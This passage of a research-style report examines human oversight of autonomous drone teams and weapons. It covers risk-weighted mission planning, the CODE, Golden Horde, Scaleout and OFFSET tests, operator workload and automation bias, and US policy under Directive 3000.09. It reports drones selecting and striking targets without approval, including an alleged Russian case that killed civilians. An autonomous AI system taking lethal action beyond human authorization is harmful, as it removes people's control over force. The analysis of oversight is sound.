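If the planner can find a route around the radar, the threat only delays B. The decision is harder if S3 itself lies inside the danger zone, because the planner must then balance the order to put S3 first against the risk of losing B.

When the operator tripled the weight of S3, the site's value to B rose from 4 points to 12. If losing an aircraft subtracts 50 points, B would have accepted a risk of up to 4/50, or 8 per cent, to photograph S3 before the change, and up to 24 per cent after it. If the risk is 15 per cent and B has no other task, B will fly in because of an order that the operator gave before anybody knew about the radar. Without that order, B would have stayed away.

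B does have another possible task, if it can still reach S2 and earn 7 points there:

| B's choice | Reward | Risk of loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to S3 | 12 | 15% | 12 − 50 × 0.15 = 4.5 |
| Fly to S2 | 7 | 0% | 7 |

The planner sends B to S2, minutes after the operator gave S3 top priority. Without an explanation, the operator might well think the order had not arrived and send it again.

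A strict priority class produces the opposite result. If S3 is alone in the top class and risk counts only in a lower one, B flies to S3 whether the risk is 15 or 60 per cent. A hard constraint on risk prevents this. With a limit of 10 per cent, B cannot fly to S3 until somebody identifies the radar or raises the limit. The operator can then decide whether S3 is worth a 15 per cent chance of losing B.

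The planner can also calculate whether B should circle while it waits for the operator's answer. Suppose the operator can find out for certain what the radar is. There is a 68 per cent chance that it guides missiles, in which case the risk rises to 22 per cent and B's best option is to take the 7 points at S2. There is a 32 per cent chance that it is harmless, in which case B can earn 12 points at S3. The average is 8.6 points. If rewards shrink by 3 per cent a minute, three minutes of circling reduce that to 7.9, which is still more than the 7 points for leaving at once. Ignoring fuel, circling stops being worthwhile after almost seven minutes.

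### When survival should yield to the mission

An aircraft's survival matters partly because it still has tasks to do. If B is shot down at S3, it can't photograph S2 afterwards or fly tomorrow. The penalty for losing it should therefore fall as it completes its tasks. A planner that uses the same 50-point penalty throughout will take too much risk at the start or too little at the end.

The mission can reasonably take priority over an aircraft's survival when the commander has said in advance that a result is worth losing an aircraft, for example pictures that would warn troops of an ambush. Survival also matters less if the aircraft is cheap or no longer has enough fuel to get home.

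Protecting people can matter more than finishing the delivery or saving the drone. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a concept for delivering spare parts to offshore wind farms in which a drone in trouble returns home or, as a last resort, deliberately crashes into the sea to protect staff and turbines. The same rule would be dangerous in disaster relief because the drone may not know of a safe place to crash, and the relief effort may also need it for further deliveries. Cargo flights between regional airports often have alternative places to land, so the balance between finishing the delivery and saving the drone changes along the route.

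Most current systems can't weigh these aims during a flight. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, drones usually rely on fixed procedures for foreseeable events such as a lost link, an engine failure or low fuel. These procedures are purely tactical, and some aren't designed to save the aircraft. The remote operator usually has to make any change of goals, but may lack a reliable link, an up-to-date picture of the surroundings, or the time to compare all the alternatives.

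They therefore want drones to deliberate about goals on board. When a drone can't carry out a task at once, it could skip it, return to it after its other tasks, or keep trying until its survival is in immediate danger. The software would generate several plans, rate each for mission success and survival, and carry out the best one. For instance, if two plans achieve every goal, it would prefer the one with an additional landing site within reach. It would still need separate, fast reactions to events such as a collision threat.

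The paper identifies this gap through a selective review of earlier work and three imagined uses. It doesn't include an algorithm or a flight test, and it covers single cargo aircraft, not teams or hostile missiles. An earlier study it cites showed that an onboard computer can weigh several criteria at once, but only to find a path to one goal.

Losing the link to the operator is also a weaker argument for onboard decisions than it first appears. Nagarajan and colleagues think that highly autonomous drones should cope without their operator, but say that they still need a lasting link to ground services for information, unless their own sensors can replace it. If jamming cuts both links, the drone has to decide with less information than the operator had. Onboard deliberation would still be useful if the operator kept the decision. B could work out the plans for S2 and S3, send both to the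 operator with their risks, and choose by itself only when no answer can arrive in time.

### Responses approved in advance

If there may be no time to ask, the commander has to decide before take-off which responses are acceptable. For B, a standing order might look like this:

| Condition | Approved response | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Possible missile radar ahead | Turn aside, circle and ask | Seven minutes |
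| No answer within the limit | Take a detour that keeps every task | Fuel reserve |
| No such detour | Leave S3, fly to S2 and report | S2 still free |
| Missile in the air | Evade in any direction | Not over the town |

The limits matter as much as the responses. Without the third one, B might fly to S2 when A is already there.

The British Army's *Strength in swarms*, on the army's 2026 experiment with drone swarms, compares such preparation to giving a soldier orders before an action, and stresses that people remain responsible for what happens. The comparison works for responsibility but less well for judgment, because a soldier ordered to avoid missile launchers may notice that a supposed launcher is a crane, while software applies the order to whatever its classifier has labelled a launcher. The commander therefore needs to consider what each approved response would do after a false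 alarm.

### DARPA's CODE tests

DARPA tested a team of aircraft against unexpected threats in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. DARPA's *CODE* describes a design in which the aircraft would continuously assess their own condition and surroundings and recommend joint actions to a single supervisor, who would approve or reject them and direct any changes to the mission. The aircraft would attack targets under established rules of engagement and adapt to losses and new threats.

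DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports on three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones stood in for strike aircraft. A human commander gave them their objectives and supervised them at first. In the more difficult scenarios, they had neither communications nor GPS for long periods, but they kept to the intent of the commander's plan and continued to find and engage targets, including pop-up targets that were not in the original plan.

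A missile battery that appears during the mission can be both a pop-up target, which the aircraft attack, and a pop-up threat, which they must survive. In these tests, a simulated air-defence network protected the targets. The aircraft still engaged targets when they had no contact with the supervisor, so rules set in advance had to replace the supervisor's approval.

Because the air defences were simulated, the tests couldn't measure how well the aircraft would survive real missiles. DARPA also doesn't report how many targets the aircraft missed or confused, or how long they took to respond. If the commander had changed the priorities after the link failed, the aircraft would not have received the change and would have kept following the outdated plan.

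### The Golden Horde bombs

A bomb has much less time than B to get an answer, because it can't circle while it waits. The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested bombs that share information and divide targets among themselves as they fall. In the first flight test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs, each with a radio, a processor and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers (Air Force Research Laboratory [AFRL], 2021).

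The bombs established contact and detected a jammer. Under the constraints loaded before the flight, the jammer was not the highest-priority target, so the software passed over it and picked the two highest-ranked targets. But the bombs carried an improper software load, and the new guidance commands never reached their navigation systems. Both bombs hit a failsafe location instead.

The software ranked the targets correctly, but the ranking did not affect where the bombs went. An engineer who checked only the ranking would have counted the test as a success. The failsafe location limited the damage, even though the fault was inside the bombs and the link between them was working.

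AFRL calls the preloaded constraints "rules of engagement", but the constraints also determined which target came first. Keeping target priorities separate from the rules on what the bombs may attack is safer, because a commander may want to raise the jammer's priority in mid-mission without changing those rules. The bombs were also limited to an approved list of plays, which they could switch on or off under set conditions, so AFRL describes the bombs as semi-autonomous.

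The next test took place on 19 February 2021, after the team had fixed the fault and checked the new software in simulations with real hardware. AFRL reports that four bombs identified a pop-up target, followed their preset rules, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. In the last test, on 25 May, two F-16s released six bombs. According to AFRL (2021), a ground station then sent the bombs a message in flight, directing them to a new high-priority target. Of the three tests, this one most closely resembles a commander changing priorities, because the new order came from outside the group after release.

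AFRL says that the final test met its objectives, but it does not say how long the message took or which target the new one replaced. None of its accounts mentions decoys or objects that the bombs had to avoid hitting. The last two tests also used only ten bombs. Even if all ten worked perfectly, a system that failed a quarter of the time would produce that result about 6 per cent of the time.

### The Swedish strike test

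In January 2026, a small drone bombed an armoured engineering vehicle on a snow-covered test range in Sweden. Onboard software from the company Scaleout had detected several objects, ranked the vehicle highest, flown the drone to it and released the explosive. Amir (2026) reported the strike in September in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* and noted that the drone had relied on a map drawn by people. People also set the mission's parameters and pressed the start button, according to InternetUA's summary of the report, *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026). A pilot stood by but never intervened.

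In *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), Scaleout explains how its software makes such a choice. The account describes a winter test at Karlskoga but names a different drone and different targets (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), so this may have been another flight. People can set the ranking criteria for each mission. During the flight, the software scores every detected object with a weighted formula and passes the highest-scoring one to the navigation software. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

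If a higher-priority target comes into view, the drone can switch to it without an operator's approval. So the people who chose the weights for ranking targets have approved the switch in advance, without knowing what the drone would find. Scaleout doesn't publish the ranking formula. If it just adds points for importance and for certainty, a truck in plain view could outrank a missile launcher half hidden by trees.

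Scaleout's software took about 30 milliseconds to process an image and located targets to within one or two metres, though fog made detection harder. These figures don't show how reliably the software distinguishes targets from other vehicles. The company gives no rate of mistaken identifications, and neither account describes a test with an ambulance or another vehicle that the drone had to leave alone.

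In the test strike that InternetUA describes, the software chose and attacked a target without the operator's help. The radio link worked throughout, so the test doesn't show how the drone would behave under jamming. It also doesn't show whether a person could have stopped the attack in time, because the operator never stepped in.

According to InternetUA, Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can choose its target in flight, finding and attacking radars whose positions were unknown at launch. For decades, then, some armed forces have been able to delegate even the use of force against a radar that appears during the mission.

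Other trials in 2026 kept that decision with a person. Prus, in *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*, reports the company's account of a test in Florida on 13 January. According to the company, one operator assigned three drones their objectives and authorized the strikes, software handled navigation and guidance, and all three drones destroyed their targets. The defence publisher Janes reports on a British test of eight vehicles on 28 April, with pilots standing by. In real use, AI would control the swarm, but people would decide on lethal force. These reports describe how people and software divide the work, but they don't compare how quickly or accurately each responds to a new threat.

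### Use in Ukraine

Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe a similar division in Ukraine. Software helps determine which drone should continue a mission, taking into account its location, payload and chance of survival. The operator studies the information the drones send back, confirms the target and decides whether to attack. If a new threat appears, a different drone can therefore continue the mission, but the operator still authorizes the strike.

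People do much of their work before the flight, when they check, locate and update the intelligence. Ukrainian forces have developed thresholds for how reliable it must be to support a mission. Fink and Westlake stress this preparation because there may be little chance to correct a mistake once the drones lose contact. An operator who confirms a target from outdated intelligence may approve the wrong strike even if the software follows every instruction.

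Fink and Westlake, who develop such systems themselves, say that software from one company, Swarmer, has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The figure doesn't show how those missions turned out, how many involved several drones, how often the software chose a drone that then survived, or how often operators rejected a proposed target.

Ukraine accuses Russia of delegating more to AI. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of several Russian drones and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. One of these, a small winged drone, was heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July when it hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. The accusation comes from one side in the war. The crash is weak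 evidence of how well the drone chose targets, because it could have chosen correctly and still hit the wall.

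## How many vehicles one person can direct

A commander can require the operator's approval for every strike, dropped task and risky route, but the operator's authority is only nominal if there is too little time to judge the requests. An operator who needs 40 seconds for each request can judge 90 an hour. If the vehicles send 150 an hour, at least 60 go unjudged.

### Neglect, interaction and waiting time

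Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, describe the usual measures of how much attention a vehicle needs. Neglect time is how long it typically performs acceptably without the operator. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs, on average, to correct it or keep it going. Waiting time is how long the vehicle performs poorly before the operator attends to it.

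Suppose each aircraft flies well for 200 seconds and then needs the operator for 40. While one aircraft flies by itself, the operator can attend to 200/40 = 5 others in turn. Adding the first aircraft gives the usual estimate of capacity, which researchers call fan-out:

capacity = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 200/40 + 1 = 6

With six aircraft, the operator is busy for 6 × 40 = 240 seconds in every 240, and the requests have to arrive in perfect rotation. In practice some aircraft wait. A simple correction adds the waiting time to the interaction time. If each aircraft waits 60 seconds, the estimate falls by half:

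capacity = 200/(40 + 60) + 1 = 3

This correction is reasonable if the operator can't use those 60 seconds for anything else, for instance because they are still working out which aircraft has a problem. It is too pessimistic if the aircraft is waiting while the operator helps another one, because the formula already includes that work.

Waiting time also depends on the number of aircraft. The table keeps the averages of 200 and 40 seconds but lets both times vary at random, as in a standard queueing model, with the operator answering requests in order:

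| Aircraft | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait per request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 7 seconds |
| 3 | 47% | 15 seconds |
| 4 | 60% | 26 seconds |
| 6 | 81% | 57 seconds |
| 8 | 93% | 104 seconds |

When aircraft B met an unexpected radar, it could wait at most 91 seconds for the operator. With three aircraft, about one request in 20 would wait longer than that. With six, about one in four would, even though the operator would be idle a fifth of the time.

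Neglect time depends not only on the aircraft but also on what counts as acceptable performance and on the authority level. An aircraft that can choose its own detours might fly for 200 seconds before it needs the operator's attention. If it has to ask about each detour, its neglect time might fall to 80 seconds, and the formula gives three aircraft instead of six. An operator who manages six aircraft on a quiet search may therefore have too many as soon as a threat appears.

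### An experiment with two to eight vehicles

Crandall and colleagues tested 64 people aged 18 to 49 in a simulated search and rescue mission. Each person directed teams of two, four, six and eight vehicles, which had eight minutes to collect objects from a building before it blew up. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a US city on a map, which stood in for interpreting a camera image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of vehicles left inside.

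Larger teams collected more objects up to a size of six vehicles, but teams of eight did not collect significantly more than teams of six. Teams of four also lost more vehicles than teams of two, and teams of six or eight lost more than teams of four.

Six vehicles therefore looks like the useful limit in this mission, but only because losing a vehicle lowered the score by no more than one object was worth. If the penalty had been equal to ten objects, a smaller team might have scored best. To determine how many vehicles an operator can handle, a commander has to decide how many losses are acceptable.

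The researchers also gave some participants automated help. One kind suggested cities on the map and was right 70 to 75 per cent of the time. The other let idle vehicles choose their own destinations unless the operator objected within 15 seconds. Participants with both kinds collected significantly more objects than those with neither, but no form of help significantly reduced the losses.

Crandall and colleagues also built a more detailed model than the capacity formula. They recorded how vehicles behaved with and without operator attention, how long operators took to choose the next vehicle, and which one they chose. Simulations based on these records closely matched the number of objects people collected without automated help. The model slightly overestimated losses in the larger teams, apparently because it could not reproduce operators' last-minute choices precisely enough.

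### When vehicles share tasks or commands

The capacity formula assumes that the operator deals with one vehicle at a time and that helping one doesn't affect the others. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), calls such work "loosely coupled". Delivery drones are an example, since each can deliver its parcel without coordinating with the rest. In "tightly coupled" work, such as lighting controlled fires along a ridge, the aircraft have to coordinate.

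A and B are tightly coupled because they divide the same three sites between them. In a larger team of this kind, one change of priority can trigger approval requests from every vehicle at once. If six aircraft send requests together, the last waits 200 seconds while the operator answers the others, even if none needed attention a minute earlier.

A command to the whole group has the opposite effect. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system in which the user marks regions of interest on a tablet and the vehicles decide among themselves how to divide their time between them. Marking a region takes no longer for 100 vehicles than for ten. If the operator spends 40 seconds on an order to 100 aircraft, that is 0.4 seconds per aircraft, and the formula gives an absurd capacity of 501.

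The limit then comes from problems with individual vehicles. If each of 100 aircraft has one fault every two hours and each fault takes the operator 40 seconds, faults alone take up 56 per cent of the operator's time. The researchers tried their system in a field test but had not yet measured how much mental effort it saved.

### OFFSET: a swarm in a mock town

That field test was part of OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a DARPA programme that tried group commands with large numbers of real vehicles. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Their evidence comes from a November 2021 exercise at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. One operator, wearing a virtual-reality headset, sent small drones and ground robots to search the buildings, find a high-value target and secure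 it.

The operator started the phases of a prepared mission plan and added orders such as "survey this building", for which the software could choose the vehicles. On 16 November the operator had 91 real vehicles and launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated ones, the operator launched 103 different vehicles. The vehicles were not necessarily all active at once, because the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the mock enemy disabled many vehicles. The next day, the same operator had more than 100 vehicles carrying out orders at one time, all of them simulated.

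Software estimated the operators' workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. It classified 377 of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, which is 3.1 per cent (the paper gives 3.2). The estimates are rough because the noise meter failed much of the time and an eye tracker didn't fit under the headset. Without eye tracking, the researchers took the visual part of the workload from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft.

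Overload was much more common at some moments than on average. While important visitors watched the start of the mission on 16 November, the software classified 16 per cent of the estimates as overload. The longest unbroken overload, the next day, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, far longer than B could have waited near the radar.

The number of vehicles did not predict overload well. In a session with 26 simulated vehicles, 72 of one operator's 761 workload estimates indicated overload, compared with 12 of 2,217 in a session with about 90 real vehicles. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had no speech data for the 26-vehicle session. The four-minute overload occurred while the mobile network was failing and the operator was restarting with 30 simulated vehicles.

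Choosing vehicles individually was a bigger problem than having many of them. One operator felt "red lined" when the automatic selection could not be trusted because it did not distinguish real drones from simulated ones. Starting a real one by mistake could have injured the safety crew, so the operator had to select drones in the launch area one by one and had no attention left for the mission. At another time, the displayed positions were at least half a minute old, and the operator described the work as "flying blind".

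The exercise provides less evidence about changing priorities. The operators had no real way to alter the structure of the mission plan through the headset, so they responded to new intelligence by issuing additional orders. They showed that one person can redirect parts of a large swarm, but not that one person can reorder the aims of a whole mission and check what is lost as a result.

The "one person" also had a crew who changed batteries, monitored safety, ran the software that relayed the orders, and sometimes told the operator which orders to give. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how an OFFSET team divided its work into five roles, including an engineer for the swarm's health and an officer for field operations. In that team, the person who set the objectives and modified the plan did not directly command the swarm.

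Both operators at Fort Campbell had helped develop the system since 2017, so they knew its faults far better than an ordinary user would. Adams told the Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was a first step towards more data and not a final solution.

### Robot teams underground

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams of robots searched tunnels and caves for hidden objects, and the rules allowed only one person to communicate with them. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that team CoSTAR used in the final. CoSTAR had run up to 11 robots in tests but usually sent in four to six. It preferred at most six mainly because the radio links could not reliably carry data from more, though fewer robots also meant less work for the operator.

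A software assistant called Copilot planned the roughly 60 tasks needed to prepare and deploy four robots, carried out some of them, and asked the operator to confirm others. In one run of the final, six robots entered the course within five and a half minutes. In an earlier round, without Copilot, each robot took more than five and a half minutes on average. The team also redesigned the display between the two rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed to Copilot alone.

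The new display also shortened the operator's review of each possible find, from about 90 seconds to a target of 15. In the capacity formula, shorter interactions let one person direct more vehicles. CoSTAR instead used the time saved to review more finds. Its software reported less certain ones, and the operator could check nearly six times as many in the same time. This was sensible in a search, where a missed object may matter more than an extra robot. Kaufmann and colleagues did not measure workload, so it isn't known how close the operator was to a limit.

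### Faults that operators don't notice

An operator with spare time may still miss a problem. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues) reports a NASA simulation in which ten certified drone pilots each directed four small drones mapping a wildfire. In some trials one drone's battery drained unusually fast, and in others worsening visibility affected all four. The pilots flew with and without an assistant that displayed a risk score, sent warnings and recommended a response.

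| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to act on the weather | 67 seconds | 34 seconds |

The times leave out the pilots who never acted, so the real difference is larger. Most pilots overlooked a failing battery, even though their workload was low throughout and they had only four drones, fewer than the capacity formula often allows. In the 2005 experiment on decision support, too, most of the waiting came from problems operators hadn't noticed.

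The pilots' ratings of their own situation awareness did not reflect this loss, averaging 27.4 without the assistant and 27.3 with it, on a scale with a maximum of 46. People can't report missing something they don't know about, so a test of situation awareness should check what operators detect.

An assistant can also lead people to accept its proposals without adequate checking, which is called automation bias. In the NASA simulation, nine of the ten pilots followed the assistant's recommendation in both kinds of emergency, and the tenth acted before it arrived. Half of the pilots carried out their first response without previewing its effect. The recommendations suited the scripted emergencies, so following them quickly was appropriate, and the experiment did not test whether pilots would reject bad advice.

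Operators who skip the preview can accept bad proposals. Suppose they preview half of all proposals, catch nine out of ten bad ones when they do, and accept everything they don't preview. They then accept 55 per cent of the bad proposals. Similar lapses let through wrongful strikes in the 2005 experiment.

The same bias can lead an operator to take the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong. If the NASA assistant had missed the battery fault, pilots who relied on its warnings might have done no better than those without it, and possibly worse. Dulchinos and colleagues recognize that such an assistant could make people pay less attention to batteries and visibility, but their assistant never missed a problem, so they could not measure this effect.

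### From simulations to trained crews

ASSURE reviewed about 100 papers on one person supervising several drones and found no field study of the kinds of missions that companies and emergency services plan to fly. Most studies used simulations, often with unrealistic flight behaviour, and their participants generally had neither a drone pilot's certificate nor other flying experience. Many relied on people's own ratings of workload or situation awareness, which can leave out the kind of thing the NASA pilots failed to notice.

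ASSURE's own results come from computer models of a supervisor. One model covered up to 100 delivery drones watched from a comfortable office, and the other up to 11 drones lighting fires on a ridge in difficult terrain. The original plan included simulations with human participants, but the team dropped them in 2021 to expand the modelling. Researchers can use the models to help choose which conditions to test, but the models can't show that a real person could supervise 100 drones safely.

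Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people recruited online seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. After a small decrease in the number of drones, they tended to rate their workload higher than if they had been watching the smaller number all along. After a small increase, they tended to rate it the same or lower. These differences disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but large increases reduced accuracy.

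If this holds outside the laboratory, taking away two aircraft may not immediately relieve an overloaded operator. But the participants watched but did not direct any vehicles, and the paper reports the differences as averages without significance tests. Hunt and colleagues also consider a single limit for every swarm impractical, because the limit varies with the task, the display and the vehicles' behaviour.

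The numbers from these studies apply poorly to trained crews. Training can shorten interaction time and teach an operator which vehicles to trust, so a crew may manage more vehicles than students can. Real danger reduces the number, because mistakes do more harm and vehicles need attention sooner. Even at Fort Campbell, where nobody was shooting, an operator gave the highest possible stress rating before the visitors' mission. The vehicles there also recognized printed markers instead of people or weapons, so operators avoided most of the doubtful identifications they would face in a real town.

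The mechanisms seen in these studies apply to combat crews better than the numbers do. Requests will also form a queue for a trained crew, and the NASA pilots, most of whom had also flown crewed aircraft, overlooked faults despite their experience. None of this evidence establishes how many vehicles a crew under fire can safely direct.

### Reducing the load

In the queueing model with six aircraft, halving the number of requests cuts the average wait from 57 to 26 seconds. Halving the time each request takes instead cuts it to 13 seconds. Both changes save the operator the same amount of work, but shorter requests help more when an aircraft needs an answer quickly.

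The timing of requests also matters. One of the OFFSET operators found it especially demanding when a colleague kept switching between asking for information and giving new tasks. A planner could hold routine requests until the operator has finished with the current aircraft, and interrupt only when waiting would rule out an option. This would also limit frequent replanning, which earlier experiments associated with higher workload.

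Explanations help an operator catch a bad proposal, but they take time to read. If an explanation adds ten seconds to a 40-second interaction, the estimated capacity falls from six aircraft to five. The NASA assistant displayed its reasons when a pilot typed "why", and several pilots wanted to see them without asking. One line such as "battery lasts 6 minutes, flight home takes 5" would probably be worth the delay, with the details available on request. The study didn't test explanations separately, so it didn't measure how many errors they prevent.

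The case for an assistant that ranks alerts is stronger, because all ten NASA pilots responded when they had one. However, that assistant combined a risk score, warnings and recommendations, and a plain battery alarm might have achieved much of the same effect. Assistants can also add work. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the first version of Copilot spared the operator from remembering tasks but required more interactions with the software, and they had to automate more of the tasks to fix this. The ranking also has to be updated when the commander's priorities change, or a fault on the aircraft heading for S3 may stay low on the list after S3 has become the most important site.

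Adding a second operator looks like the simplest remedy. In the queueing model, giving each operator three aircraft reduces the average wait from 57 to 15 seconds. If both can answer requests from all six aircraft, the average falls to 6 seconds, but both then have to keep track of all six.

At Fort Campbell, two operators shared the swarm in the final session and split the town into eastern and western halves. One found the work easier, but the other found it harder because they had to talk more and work out whose orders had caused what near the boundary. The researchers measured only the first operator's workload, which never reached overload, but network failures left both operators with little to do for part of the session. The two could speak to each other but could not see each other's orders until the vehicles had received them.

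## What law and policy require of the operator

Rules set some levels of authority before the vehicles take off. The operator of aircraft A and B may let them divide three sites between themselves, but would have much less freedom to delegate if B carried a missile. On a civil flight, the same operator might need special permission to direct B while A is in the air.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sorts weapons by who selects the target:

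| Category | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator, who picks a target or a specific group of targets | Depends on the weapon |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Possibly nothing |

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track targets, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. If two armed drones use an auction to swap missile launchers that an operator selected as targets, the swap alone doesn't make the system autonomous, because the operator still chose what they attack. The system would be autonomous if the drones could attack any launcher they found, because a general type of target doesn't count as a specific group. The drone in the Swedish strike test was also autonomous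 by this definition, because it ranked the objects it detected and attacked the highest-ranked one.

Weapons in every category must complete an attack within a time and area that match the operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get further input from the operator. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to take, which the system will take, and how to switch functions on and off.

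The armed services must test each system under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. This is especially important for vehicles that bid against each other for tasks, because the division of work depends on all the bids, so testers can't predict it from one vehicle. The services must also retest the software after changes, train and certify the operators, and have lawyers review the weapon.

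Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. An operator who raises the priority of an approved target would be unlikely to trigger a new review, but a software update that lets the planner choose among new kinds of target could.

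The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. It also exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. According to War on the Rocks, such defences for bases and ships have existed for decades, and ordinary reviews are enough to keep them safe. But the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles depends on supervision, so it may not cover vehicles meant to keep firing after they lose their link.

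The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists an enacted law that requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must include the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so none of this applies to A and B while they are unarmed. It does not cover a reassignment that drops S2, even if troops were relying on those photographs.

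### Why a person need not approve every engagement

The directive defines a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human input, and sets out how officials can approve one. It therefore does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy.

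Speed is one reason for this. If 20 missiles approach a ship within a minute and an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, the ship can fire at only 12. Supporters of the policy would say that the commander exercised judgment earlier, by deciding to switch the system on and choosing where and against what to use it. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive similarly, as requiring people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually.

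The word "appropriate" has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 statement to the United Nations in which the United States described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the setting. This flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers both ship defences and small drones. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per operator, so an operator with 40 drones and ten seconds to approve their plan might comply, depending on what the reviewers had accepted.

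Commanders and manufacturers can be stricter than the directive. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack under supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to Just Security. Just Security also found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though the Pentagon has not directly denied it.

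Outsiders find it hard to check how the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls for transparent reviews and few waivers, and notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

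There is some evidence that officials don't always follow the Pentagon's guidance on AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects in 2026. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project once it was in use. Those principles come from a memo separate from Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't show that any weapon violated the directive.

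### The 2026 order to revise the directive

The directive's 2023 text remained in force throughout 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Operators therefore need to check which version applies to their system, since a waiver or approval may refer to an older one.

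The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* concludes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than an outside regulator, accountable for the use of AI. In a letter to the Pentagon, the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego warned of the risks of a hurried revision that shortened testing, weakened safeguards or left commanders less room for judgment.

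Committees in both houses of Congress also proposed rules in their drafts of the 2027 defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate committee's draft, which would require autonomous weapons to:

- let human operators supervise them and give those operators enough data to do so;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe for taking manual control;
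- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The Senate draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would still allow autonomous weapons, but it would spell out part of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means.

The House committee's draft matters more for a change of priorities. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the draft would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Depending on the final wording, the software that divides tasks among vehicles could fall under the directive even when it doesn't control a weapon itself. *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues for treating the whole chain of steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon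 system.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2016 they set up a group of government experts to continue the talks. The convention's members decide by consensus, so even one state can block an agreement that most others want.

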